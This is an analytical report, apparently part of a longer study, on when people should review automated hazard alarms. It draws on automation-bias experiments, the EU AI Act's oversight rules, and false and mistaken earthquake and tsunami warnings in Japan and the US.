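An operator can go wrong by believing a false alarm or by believing that no alarm means no danger. How far to trust either depends on the machine's threshold. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used a mine-detection aid with two settings. Each gave the right answer for 83 of every 100 images, half of which contained a mine, but the errors differed:

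| Setting of the aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 39 of 45 (87%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |
| Sensitive | 45 of 57 (79%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

With the strict setting, people should act readily on alarms and double-check when there is no alarm. With the sensitive setting, they should check alarms more and rely more on silence. Disasters are so rare that almost every silence is correct, and operators quickly learn not to check for missed events.

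Kunar measured how often people miss a problem when they rely on software that fails to flag it. Nineteen students judged sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, while software drew a box around suspicious areas. The box was in the right place for 60 of the cancers and in the wrong place for 20, and the other 20 had no box. Participants missed more cancers when there was no box than when the box was in the wrong place, which at least gave them a reason to search.

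Vicente and Matute, by contrast, found no significant difference between wrongly positive and wrongly negative suggestions. Their AI gave an explicit answer for every sample, but Kunar's software, like most alarm systems, gave no signal when it found nothing. An agency that expects its operators to catch what the machine misses is therefore giving them the task Kunar's participants did worst. It might get better results if the machine displayed its negative findings ("no smoke detected, visibility poor"), though these experiments did not test that.

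### What reduced the errors

In Kunar's second experiment, participants judged each mammogram unaided, then saw the software's boxes and gave a final answer. They missed fewer cancers than when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. But viewing the boxes has to be compulsory. When participants in the first experiment could choose whether to see them, they did so for only 34% of the images. Their misses rose from 26% to 32%, while their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Kunar also cites eye-tracking work in which people searched less of an image when they knew software would check it afterwards.

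A duty scientist who looked first would interpret the river gauges or seismograms before seeing the machine's estimate. This would lengthen the review, which flood forecasters usually have time for but tsunami scientists may not.

Most remedies have failed to reduce how often people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Adding test cases did help. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. Mixing 50 test displays into 250 real ones raised the detection of real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the tests had included it.

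Operators could get such tests as simulated alarms during a normal shift, much as airport security already projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. The simulated events would have to resemble real ones, so drilling only on giant earthquakes might do little to prepare a tsunami center for a tsunami caused by a landslide. Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over a second human reader.

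Telling people about the machine's errors helps somewhat. Students followed fewer bad suggestions when Vicente and Matute told them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they were told that it was right 80% of the time. *Check the box!*, an experiment on software for choosing job applicants, compared telling people about system errors with making them responsible for the decision. Participants who knew about the errors clicked an average of 22 times on a page of detailed evidence, compared with 15 for those who were responsible and 12 for the control group. The comparison is only suggestive because each group had about 30 people and the results varied widely within groups.

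Researchers have given confidence scores and explanations more attention than the evidence justifies. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but other features of those experiments could explain the difference. Kokje and colleagues cite two earlier face-matching studies in which a graded similarity score was no better than a plain "match" or "mismatch".

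There is less direct evidence on independent data, the remedy that the two-detector model supports. In the clinical cases that Campagner and colleagues studied, people and AI together could outperform either alone despite automation bias, as long as they tended to make errors on different cases.

### The study in which AI beat people by 39%

An agency might consider leaving people out if they check machines so imperfectly. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) did not involve warnings, although it seems to support this choice. The hazard news site watchers.news reported the study under the headline "Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%".

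The study's participants and AI sorted material from past disasters in five steps. They decided whether a tweet with a picture was informative, what kind of humanitarian need it concerned, and how much damage it showed. Then they judged damage in a satellite image and in a drone image. At each step they could ask for another example instead of answering. The AI was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The 39% figure is that gap divided by the people's score.

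The 61 people were 30 disaster volunteers, 19 victims and 12 "stakeholders" who had worked in rescue or relief. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts, gave them a short tutorial and showed them none of the AI's output. The AI's classifiers had been trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets, labelled by the same annotators. This gave the AI a large advantage in learning what counted as a correct answer, including what belonged under "Other relevant information", one of the four categories of humanitarian need. A simple benchmark that always chose the classifiers' top-scoring label was right 82% of the time, so the "structured" part of the system did not account for most of the gap.

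Dcruz and colleagues also argue that fatigue made people less accurate as they did more scenarios. Their evidence is too limited to establish a decline, because it compares only one person from each group, the one who completed the most scenarios, with that group's average. The stakeholder and the victim scored below their groups' averages, but the volunteer scored above (64% against 61%).

The study is very weak evidence about duty officers, because its participants labeled unfamiliar pictures and it didn't measure how well they could check the AI's answers. A duty officer knows one hazard, can consult instruments and colleagues, and judges whether an alarm is real.

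### Would trained officers do better?

Automation bias is probably weaker among experts doing realistic tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by rushing. The four without it all tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but in a much weaker form.

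Expertise gives no such protection against missing rare events, if Caruso and colleagues are right. Together these findings suggest that an experienced officer is more likely to hold back a real alarm than to pass a false one without thinking. That is an inference from radiologists and baggage screeners, who see a real target far more often than a tsunami scientist does. (The section on tornado warnings covers experiments with working forecasters.)

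### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias.

According to SAPEA, the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) covers general warning tools only where they directly affect emergency dispatch. If that is right, most disaster warning is not high-risk under the Act. A camera system that determines where fire engines are sent would be high-risk, but a model used to alert forecasters to a rising river would not, unless it came under another heading, such as the safety of critical infrastructure.

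The duties don't apply yet, even to the systems that qualify. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that it postponed the deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and left the human oversight duty unchanged. The deadline for other high-risk systems is in August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

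The awareness requirement is reasonable but weak, judging by the experiments. Warnings made people follow fewer bad suggestions, but the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment still made more errors than people with no AI. Vicente and Matute also note that the law does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Awareness of automation bias also does not help with rare events, where the danger is that the overseer rejects a correct alarm. Telling operators only to be more skeptical of the machine could make that error more common.

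## Earthquake warnings: sent by machine, cancelled by people

Earthquake warnings leave no time for a person to check them first, so software sends the public alert and people can only withdraw it afterwards. In December 2025 the American system warned of an earthquake that had not happened, and in October 2026 the Japanese system estimated a distant magnitude 6.9 earthquake at magnitude 9.9.

### Locating an earthquake from its first waves

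An earthquake's P waves travel at roughly 6 kilometers a second and rarely do damage. The S waves behind them travel at about 3.5 kilometers a second and shake the ground much harder. A warning system detects the P waves at the stations nearest the source and sends an alert that overtakes the S waves.

The software finds the source by comparing arrival times. If P waves reach station A two seconds before station B, the source is about 12 kilometers closer to A than to B. The points that fit that description form a curve on a map. A third station gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross. This works best when the stations surround the source. If the quake is far out at sea or abroad, all the stations are on one side of it, and very different locations fit the arrival times almost equally well.

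The magnitude estimate depends on the location. Ground motion weakens with distance, so the software corrects each reading for the distance between the station and the estimated source. If it places the source too far away, the correction is too large and so is the magnitude. The software then uses the magnitude and each district's distance from the estimated source to predict how hard the district will shake, so an error in the location affects that prediction too.

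If the nearest station is 20 kilometers from a shallow quake, P waves reach it after 3.3 seconds. The Japan Meteorological Agency's running tally, *Earthquake Early Warnings Issued*, shows that its system took another 4.3 seconds to issue a warning for a magnitude 5.8 quake near Nemuro in October 2025. At that speed, the alert goes out 7.6 seconds after the quake begins. By then the S waves have travelled 27 kilometers, and nobody within that distance gets a warning. A town 100 kilometers away gets 21 seconds, minus the time phones take to receive the message.

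If an operator spent 20 seconds reviewing the data, the zone without warning would grow to 97 kilometers, and the town would have one second of warning left. Except in the largest earthquakes, the worst shaking is close to the source, so the review would take the warning away from most of the people who need it. Software is also often slower than the example assumes. JMA's *Earthquake Early Warnings in 2022* lists gaps between detection and warning that mostly range from 4 to 20 seconds for that year's warnings.

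### What a few more seconds would buy

The software could wait a little longer itself. How much this helps varies enormously from one quake to the next.

Waiting would have improved the estimate for the earthquake near Nemuro very little. The system issued ten versions in the minute after detection, all with a magnitude of 6.1 or 6.2. The first version predicted shaking of upper 5 on Japan's scale, which runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into "lower" and "upper". The second version, two-tenths of a second later, correctly predicted lower 5.

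On August 24, 2026, the Institute of Care-life, a disaster reduction laboratory in Chengdu, sent its users an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Yibin, a city in Sichuan. The true magnitude was 4.7. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the institute's network estimated 7.7 five seconds after the quake, 6.4 after six seconds, 3.7 after seven and 4.1 after eight, before settling at 3.9. The institute apologized and said that some error is inevitable when software estimates a magnitude before the earthquake has ended.

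An error of three magnitude units means overestimating the energy by a factor of about 32,000. Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the error and extended the zone without warning by only 7 kilometers. But the institute would have to wait those two seconds in every earthquake to prevent a rare error, and the people who would lose their warning are those closest to the source.

### How often Japan's warnings are right

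JMA sends "forecasts" to specialist users, such as companies that run their own alert services, and "warnings" to the public. The software issues a warning when it predicts shaking of lower 5 or more or, since February 2023, strong long-period motion, which sways tall buildings. Forecasts have a much lower threshold. By JMA's monthly counts, the system produced 18,849 forecasts between October 2007 and October 2025, and only 315 of those quakes led to a public warning. This resembles the earlier suggestion for wildfire cameras, in which specialists get the raw alarms and the public gets a filtered set, except that Japan filters with a higher threshold instead of an operator.

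*Earthquake Early Warnings Issued in 2022* (Isami) reports that JMA issued 15 warnings that year. Shaking reached intensity lower 5 somewhere in ten of those cases, but not in the other five. Five other quakes reached lower 5 without a warning. That gives a hit rate of 67% and a false alarm ratio of 33%. One year is a small sample, and the errors were often small. The system had predicted intensity 4, one level too low, for all five missed quakes, and at least two of the five false alarms produced intensity 4.

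JMA's own accuracy score for 2022 was 85.6%. The score uses the shaking predicted in the last version of each warning (JMA, 2023), but people take cover when they get the first version.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether an operator would be worthwhile. The inequality from the section on arithmetic uses the ratio of false alarms to correct warnings, which was one to two in 2022. With the same assumptions about the operator, and a 20-second review that leaves a warning with a fifth of its value, the check is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct warning is less than about 0.6 times the harm of a false one. Hardly anyone would value the two that way. The case against approval before release therefore holds even if the software isn't very accurate, as long as it is right more often than wrong and the review uses up most of the lead time.

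### Safeguards in place of an operator

The most common automatic safeguard is to require more than one station to detect the shaking. A truck, a lightning strike or a broken instrument can cause a false signal at one station, but is unlikely to cause one at a nearby station at the same time.

Waiting for a second station to detect a quake delays the warning until the P waves reach that station. If a quake begins 10 kilometers below one station, and the next is 20 kilometers away, the P waves arrive at the first after 1.7 seconds and at the second after 3.7. Waiting for both delays the warning by two seconds, during which the stronger S waves travel about 7 kilometers. A denser network shortens the delay, as does a rule that requires fewer stations. The delay is longer offshore, where instruments are sparse.

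Japan applies the two-station rule only to public warnings, and accepts some false forecasts in return for speed. On August 1, 2016, the system issued a forecast of intensity 7, the highest level, for an earthquake centered near Futtsu on Tokyo Bay. JMA's *On the Earthquake Early Warning (Forecast) of August 1, 2016* (2016) attributes the forecast to noise at a single station. The agency cancelled it 15 seconds later because the surrounding stations had recorded no shaking, and the two-station rule prevented a public warning.

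The rule gave less protection than this suggests. According to Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026), the forecast was meant for specialists but also reached smartphone app users. Cancelling a forecast also does not fix the instrument that caused it, and a second forecast followed three minutes after the first, set off by what JMA believed was the same kind of noise.

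When a single station causes a mistaken forecast, JMA typically cancels it about 15 seconds later. JMA's *Cases in Which Forecasts Were Canceled* includes five forecasts from 2008 and 2009 that the agency withdrew 10 to 19 seconds after issuing them. Lightning near a station in Gifu caused one, and two others came from real but tiny earthquakes that only one station detected. Software almost certainly made these cancellations, since a person would have had little time to review the forecast and withdraw it.

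Google's Android Earthquake Alerts relies even more heavily on agreement between sensors, because its sensors are ordinary phones and one phone cannot distinguish an earthquake from a slammed door. Google's servers look for many phones in the same area that start to shake at about the same time, and send alerts without human review. Anything else that makes many phones vibrate together could trigger a false alert.

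Other safeguards discard or replace suspicious data, which takes almost no time but can cause errors. On August 18, 2025, the system temporarily estimated a magnitude 4.6 quake off Japan's Pacific coast at 6.4. JMA's *Processing of the Enshunada Earthquake of August 18, 2025* traces the error to a safeguard on two seafloor stations, each of which measures velocity and acceleration. When either reading went outside a set range, the software held both at their previous values for several seconds.

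The safeguard of holding a value inflated the estimated magnitude because JMA calculates magnitude from displacement, which the software obtains by integrating acceleration twice. A constant acceleration *a* held for *t* seconds adds a displacement of ½*at*², so a reading frozen for five seconds adds 25 times as much as one frozen for one second. JMA changed the permitted range and took the two stations out of the warning system for a week. Only specialist users saw the mistake, because the predicted shaking never exceeded intensity 4.

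The software can also go wrong when every station works properly. On January 5, 2018, two earthquakes happened at the same time in Toyama and off Ibaraki, on opposite sides of the country. According to JMA's *Technical Improvements to Earthquake Early Warning* (2023), the system treated them as one quake and overestimated the shaking. At the time, it located quakes with several methods and then determined whether their results belonged to the same event. In September 2023, JMA replaced these methods with a single one that processes all the data together. A Kyoto University project that includes researchers from JMA's own institute has been trying to reduce such errors further with machine learning. *Development of Hybrid Earthquake Early Warning Using Machine Learning*, the project's summary in Japan's KAKEN database of research grants, attributes the remaining large false alarms to the separate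 processing of data from different sensor networks.

### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

Early on December 4, 2025, phones in Nevada and California received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. ShakeAlert, the USGS system, had generated the warning, which reached people as far away as San Francisco.

Five stations near the state border had sent readings that together looked like a quake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation for each:

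| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centers |
| One | A broken seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a city |

Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had also played a role. Angie Lux, a project scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps operate ShakeAlert, said the station's malfunction had disrupted data transmission. She added that the system should have discarded the bad data but didn't. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) quotes both scientists.

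Requiring several stations to agree works only if they fail independently, and three of these five failed together. For example, if each of five stations sent a false reading in one minute out of every 1,000 (an invented figure) and the faults were independent, all five would coincide about once in two billion years. If a single communications fault affected three of the stations, and was as common as the other faults, only three faults would have to coincide, which would happen about once in 1,900 years. A network with 300 such groups would falsely detect an earthquake about every six years. Real faults can also last much longer than a minute, which makes them more likely to overlap.

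Five stations that share a data link can all be wrong for the same reason, just as an operator and a machine can both mistake fog for smoke. They provide fewer than five independent measurements, so software that counts stations needs to account for shared equipment. Using stations spread over a wider area would also help, but the P waves would take longer to reach them all.

USGS acknowledged that its software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case". Technicians temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. In January 2026 the agency was working on changes to how the software recognizes and handles false triggers, while still requiring extremely fast detection. It did not propose a human check before alerts are released.

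USGS withdrew the earthquake from its website "moments later", according to Graff. A spokesman for the Interior Department, the agency's parent, said "the appropriate experts" had handled the fault quickly. But people had already received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on, and correcting the website could not recall those alerts. Five members of Congress from California (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to USGS that the alert had confused emergency managers as well as the public. They asked how ShakeAlert validates unusual readings before it issues an alert, and whether the agency was considering further verification.

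California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the incident highlighted federal funding cuts and layoffs, and the Interior Department replied that the cause was purely technical. Both could be right, since staff have to maintain power supplies and data links. But USGS's account of the faults contains no evidence that the cuts caused them.

Lux said that this was the first time ShakeAlert had mistakenly sent a warning since it began issuing them in October 2019. One such error in just over six years is a good record, but it covers only one kind of mistake. A system can also miss earthquakes, or warn people about a real one but misjudge who will feel strong shaking. In simulations by Minson and colleagues, misses were by far the more common error for very strong shaking. An operator checking alerts for nonexistent earthquakes would have had one false alert to catch in those six years and would have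 delayed every correct one.

### How a 6.9 became a 9.9

At about 12:38 p.m. on October 16, 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, about 160 kilometers underground. Two minutes later, JMA's system warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, with shaking of up to intensity 7 in northern Japan. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, was magnitude 9.5. The warning covered the country from Hokkaido to the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo, and sounded on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). The strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1, in Hakodate.

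JMA ruled out a cyberattack that afternoon and gave a first technical explanation at 5:30 p.m. The system had applied a magnitude formula for domestic earthquakes to a source far from Japan. According to TECH+'s *JMA Explains Withdrawn Warning in Second Report* (2026), the system had also calculated the magnitude from one location and predicted the shaking from another, when it should have used the same location for both. JMA's map showed these two points separately from the true source near Kamchatka.

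The agency had put an emergency fix in place by the next day, according to Keitai Watch's *JMA Makes Emergency Fix after False M9.9 Warning* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* summarizes the agency's November 17 announcement that it had repaired two defects. One was the programming error that allowed the two calculations to use different locations. ta3's *Japan Frightened by Warning of Extreme Earthquake* (2026), a Slovak report based on the Kyodo news agency, adds that the original location estimate had fallen outside the range the program covers, and the program had adjusted it to fit. This would explain the extreme result, because the software corrects for waves weakening over distance and so calculates a large magnitude for a distant location. If it then predicts the shaking from a nearby location, a quake of that magnitude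 appears devastating. Using either location for both calculations would probably not have led to such a severe prediction.

The other defect was the absence of a safeguard that JMA had added after a false warning in 2020. On July 30 of that year, the system warned Tokyo and 14 other prefectures of strong shaking, but nobody there felt any shaking. JMA's *Emergency Improvements to Earthquake Early Warning* (2020) explains that the software had put the source in the wrong place and then used a reading from an island more than 800 kilometers away from it. JMA then limited the magnitude calculation to stations within 700 kilometers of the estimated source. In 2022, someone left this rule out by mistake during a system update, and nobody noticed for four years.

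Earthquakes at the edge of the network or beyond it have caused repeated trouble:

| Date | Actual earthquake | System's estimate | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2020 | 5.8, near Torishima | 7.3, south of the Boso Peninsula | Public in 15 prefectures |
| May 9, 2022 | 6.6, near Yonaguni | 8.0, in Taiwan | Public |
| June 8, 2026 | 8.2, near the Philippines | 5.4, in Miyagi | Specialist users |
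| October 16, 2026 | 6.9, near Kamchatka | 9.9, in the Kuril Islands | Public from Hokkaido to Tokai |

Isami attributes the 2022 error to the lack of stations west of the source. In the June 2026 case, waves from the Philippines reached Japan about seven minutes after the quake, and the software classified them as a moderate earthquake in northeastern Japan. It predicted intensity 4, too low for a public warning. JMA promised in its *Notice on Distributed Data* (2026) to work on better ways to identify distant earthquakes. The agency therefore knew of the general weakness four months before the magnitude 9.9 warning, although it evidently did not know that one of its safeguards was missing.

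Requiring several stations to agree does not help in these cases. The stations recorded real seismic waves and agreed with one another, but their data could not establish where the waves came from. The Nevada stations, by contrast, agreed on an event that none of them had detected.

People could have prevented the October warning when they updated the software in 2022. A rule that matters only in rare earthquakes can disappear without changing the system's everyday output. Running the July 2020 recordings through the new version would probably have exposed the omission within minutes, and engineers can take as long as they need for such a test. JMA has since said it improved how it manages its programming.

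### Eight minutes to a cancellation

JMA withdrew the warning at about 12:48 p.m., eight minutes after issuing it. It had never before withdrawn a public earthquake warning, not even in July 2020, when no shaking followed the warning.

This cancellation took eight minutes, whereas the agency had cancelled the 2016 forecast in 15 seconds. In 2016 the neighboring stations detected no shaking, so a simple test could reject the event. In October 2026 many stations were recording waves from a real earthquake, and that test would probably have passed it. The software kept revising its estimate instead of rejecting the event, so officials had to recognize that the whole event was wrong. *Magnitude 9.9 Earthquake Warning for the Kuril Islands* (Akiyama, 2026), a blog post from that afternoon, mentions a 36th version that still showed magnitude 9.9.

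Akiyama, a blogger in Tokyo, recognized it too. On a public website that displays ground motion across Japan, the circle marking the predicted waves spread over the map, but the stations it passed barely changed color. A screenshot from 12:46 already shows this. Software could make the same comparison. It could withdraw the alert, or at least summon an operator, if it had predicted violent shaking but station after station recorded almost nothing when the waves should have arrived. The check would not delay warnings, because it would run only after they were issued. It would need careful design, because it could do great harm if it cancelled a correct warning just because some stations had lost power.

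The cancellation came too late to affect how people took cover. S waves travel almost 1,700 kilometers in eight minutes, so most people in the warned area could already tell that the predicted shaking hadn't arrived. The cancellation still helped end the disruption. Central Japan Railway's earthquake protection system had cut power to the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, from Shin-Yokohama to Toyohashi. Trains there resumed at 12:55, seven minutes after the cancellation. JMA issued no tsunami warning or advisory. Scientists make that decision separately and have minutes instead of seconds to do it.

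Places far from the earthquake might have had time for a short review before release. S waves take nearly five minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers, so a one-minute check would use about a fifth of that time. A system could alert nearby districts at once and hold the message for distant ones. But only giant earthquakes cause dangerous shaking so far from where they start, and their faults can break over hundreds of kilometers, which brings the source closer to the distant districts. The officials would also have to work much faster than they did in October, because an eight-minute review would have ended after the waves had passed.

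People also complained about how the cancellation sounded. According to Metropolis, some phones played the same chime for it as for the original warning, so people who had just calmed down heard what sounded like a second warning. Akiyama's iPhone made a single soft ring instead. Kim (2026), in *Japan Panics over a 9.9 Megaquake Warning*, quotes an online request that JMA cancel warnings silently. That would go too far, because people who are sheltering under a table or have left a building may not look at a silent phone. A distinct sound, the same on every phone, would get their attention without suggesting new danger.

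Other channels spread the warning more effectively than the correction. The Japanese prime minister's disaster account on X posted the warning in seven parts, and Akiyama found that the first had about 4.7 million views by 1:25 p.m. At that point, 37 minutes after the cancellation, Akiyama could find no post on the account that withdrew it. People who wanted to check for themselves had trouble doing so, because the rush of users made X and Yahoo's search temporarily unavailable, as Kim reports. (Hawaii's correction of a false missile alert, covered in a later section, was much slower still.)

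Customers of NTT Docomo, one of Japan's main mobile carriers, never received the warning. Akinai (2026), in *Earthquake Warning Fails to Reach Docomo Phones*, reports that part of the data was in an unfamiliar format that Docomo's system could not process. On October 16 this spared its customers a false alarm. In a real earthquake, a message in the same format would have left them without a warning, and a JMA operator who had checked and approved it would have had no reason to suspect this. Docomo repaired the fault, and the government said it would ask the other four carriers to check their systems.

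## Tsunami warnings: a duty scientist with minutes to decide

A tsunami travels much more slowly than seismic waves. Its speed in water of depth *h* is √(*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. This is about 200 meters a second where the ocean is 4,000 meters deep and 100 where it is 1,000 meters deep. A tsunami that starts 100 kilometers offshore and crosses water 1,000 meters deep takes about 17 minutes to reach land, so scientists can spend a few minutes checking what the software has found.

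### From the alarm to the first bulletin

The US National Weather Service runs two tsunami warning centers. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska covers Canada and every US state except Hawaii. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) in Honolulu covers Hawaii and the US island territories, and advises other governments around the Pacific.

Slides from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, describe the steps at PTWC. Software detects the first seismic waves, works out which belong to the same earthquake, calculates a location and magnitude, and sounds an alarm. A duty scientist refines both estimates on screen, compares them with the center's criteria and sends the first bulletin, so a person approves it before release.

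The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) has two people on duty around the clock, one working and one on standby, according to its director and a colleague (McCreery and Kong, 2022, *Tsunami Training Video*). They respond to an alarm within a minute. The first message goes out three to five minutes after a nearby earthquake and five to eight minutes after a distant one. In 2005, scientists still answered night alarms from their living quarters, which took two minutes instead of the 30 seconds it took from the center. Staffing the center at night saved those 90 seconds and kept the scientists' review in place.

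The scientist has little freedom over the first message. Under the National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022), the criteria for most first alerts use only the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. The scientist mainly checks that these three inputs are right, and a preset table determines what to send and to whom. The scientist's judgment matters more later, when forecasts for neighboring stretches of coast differ.

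In Japan, JMA uses a library of simulations instead of a table. Koizumi, Nakamura and colleagues, who work at the agency, describe about 100,000 simulated earthquakes with the tsunami heights and arrival times that each would cause. After a real earthquake, the system finds the closest matches, and JMA issues warnings for any of 66 coastal regions. None of this requires AI. The target is three minutes, and JMA's *National Report* (2025) shows how often it meets it:

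| Earthquake | First alert | First clearly timed wave in Japan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Philippines, December 2023 | 19 min | 163 min |
| Noto Peninsula, January 2024 | 2 min | 3 min |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | 3 min | 16 min |
| Hyuganada Sea, August 2024 | 2 min | 24 min |
| Hyuganada Sea, January 2025 | 10 min | 21 min |

The Noto earthquake's tsunami reached Toyama one minute after the warning, so a slightly longer review would have left the city with no warning. The alert in January 2025 probably took ten minutes because the first magnitude estimate was too low to call for one. JMA revised the estimate using the W phase, a slow seismic signal that gives a better measure of large earthquakes but takes longer to record.

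Sometimes the software lacks usable earthquake data. In October 2023, waves of up to 0.7 meters reached the island of Hachijojima from a source whose location and magnitude JMA still lists as unknown. The agency issued an advisory anyway and revised it four times in under two hours.

The US centers rely on each other, rather than on automatic release, in case nobody answers an alarm. If one center sends nothing within a set time after a significant event and the other cannot reach it, the other issues the messages.

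### Warning before anyone has measured a wave

Centers could avoid most false alarms by waiting until an instrument detects a tsunami, but this would leave people on nearby coasts little time to escape. In July 2025, an earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The nearest deep-ocean sensor, a seabed pressure gauge that transmits through a buoy, recorded the wave's peak about 35 minutes after the earthquake. Russian stations began recording the tsunami at 38 minutes, so a warning that waited for the sensor to record the peak would have given people there about three minutes.

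Coastal gauges are even less useful for a first warning, because they detect the wave only when it reaches a coast. When JMA began replacing old gauges at 18 sites in October 2025, it told the public that this would not affect first warnings, because it issues them without waiting for tsunami observations.

US rules favor issuing a warning when the danger is uncertain. A center issues a warning if it expects waves of more than a meter "or the expected impact is unknown", and it does not forecast wave heights until readings from at least one sea-level gauge have confirmed or corrected the model.

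Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 20 earthquakes that meet the warning criteria sends a dangerous wave to the nearest coast, and that waiting for a measurement would make the warning useless there. Warning every time is then worthwhile if the benefit of a correct warning is more than 19 times the harm of a false one, which is easily true for a wave that could kill thousands of people. The center's false alarm ratio would be 95% even if its scientists made no mistakes, because the measurements needed to distinguish the dangerous earthquake from the other 19 wouldn't be available when they had to decide.

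### Japan, March 2011: an estimate that looked right

At 14:46 on March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan. JMA estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and issued a warning three minutes later. The earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.9 would have.

The error came from JMA's fast formula, which uses the strength of seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. In earthquakes above magnitude 8, much of the additional energy goes into waves with longer periods, so the formula gives nearly the same result for a magnitude 9 as for a magnitude 8.

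The agency did consider whether the estimate was plausible. According to JMA's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the area, and it accepted the estimate of 7.9 because it fell within that range. This check could not catch the error because the expected magnitude and the formula's estimate were both too low. JMA later found that a calculation from accelerometer records would have reached 8.8 within 140 seconds.

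These were the predicted heights for the three worst-hit prefectures, along with the highest readings from gauges that the tsunami then damaged or cut off:

| | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecast after 4 minutes | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Forecast after 28 minutes | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Forecast after 45 minutes | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |
| Measured | at least 8.6 m | at least 8.5 m | at least 9.3 m |

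JMA had planned to calculate a better magnitude after 15 minutes, but the shaking exceeded the range of most of the seismometers it needed. At about 15:10, a GPS buoy 10 kilometers off the coast rose sharply, and four minutes later JMA raised the forecast. Pressure gauges farther out could have shown the tsunami sooner, but the agency had no procedure for using them in warnings. It obtained a magnitude of 8.8 only after about 50 minutes, when it had already corrected the forecast using sea-level data.

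The corrections came too late for some people. Jackson reports in *In wake of Japan disaster, scientists aim for faster and more accurate tsunami warnings* that destruction on the coast began 15 minutes after the earthquake. JMA thinks the low forecasts may have led people to believe their seawalls would hold. It also announced early observations of waves as small as 0.2 meters, which may have persuaded some people to stop evacuating. About 20,000 people died or went missing, though nobody can say how many a better first forecast would have saved.

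JMA concluded that a first warning must not be too low, because the second may not reach people who have lost power. Since 2013, JMA has assumed the largest earthquake considered possible in an area whenever it suspects that it has underestimated a very large one there. The bulletin then describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in meters, and JMA replaces the words with numbers after about 15 minutes. JMA deliberately chose a rule that produces more overestimates.

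### California, December 2024: a warning without a damaging wave

At 10:44 a.m. on December 5, 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off northern California. The National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning at 10:49 and cancelled it at 11:54 (KALW's *The National Weather Service Tsunami Warning for California and Oregon was canceled*, 2024). The warning covered about 500 miles of coast. It applied to at least 5.3 million people in California (the Associated Press' *Tsunami warning canceled after earthquake off California coast*, 2024). Schools in two towns evacuated, and the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system stopped its trains (NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024*).

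An early magnitude of 7.3 was somewhat too high, but the main weakness was that the criteria were based on location, depth and magnitude and left out how the fault moved. Its two sides slid past each other mostly horizontally, which displaces much less water than when one side rises.

Seismologist Jackie Caplan-Auerbach said in Temblor's *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* that this probably wasn't the type of earthquake to cause a tsunami, but did not think that was a reason to tell people not to worry. Strong shaking can also cause a seabed landslide, which can generate a tsunami whichever way the fault moves. An early estimate of the fault's movement might have justified a smaller warning area, but it would have been a poor reason not to warn the nearest towns.

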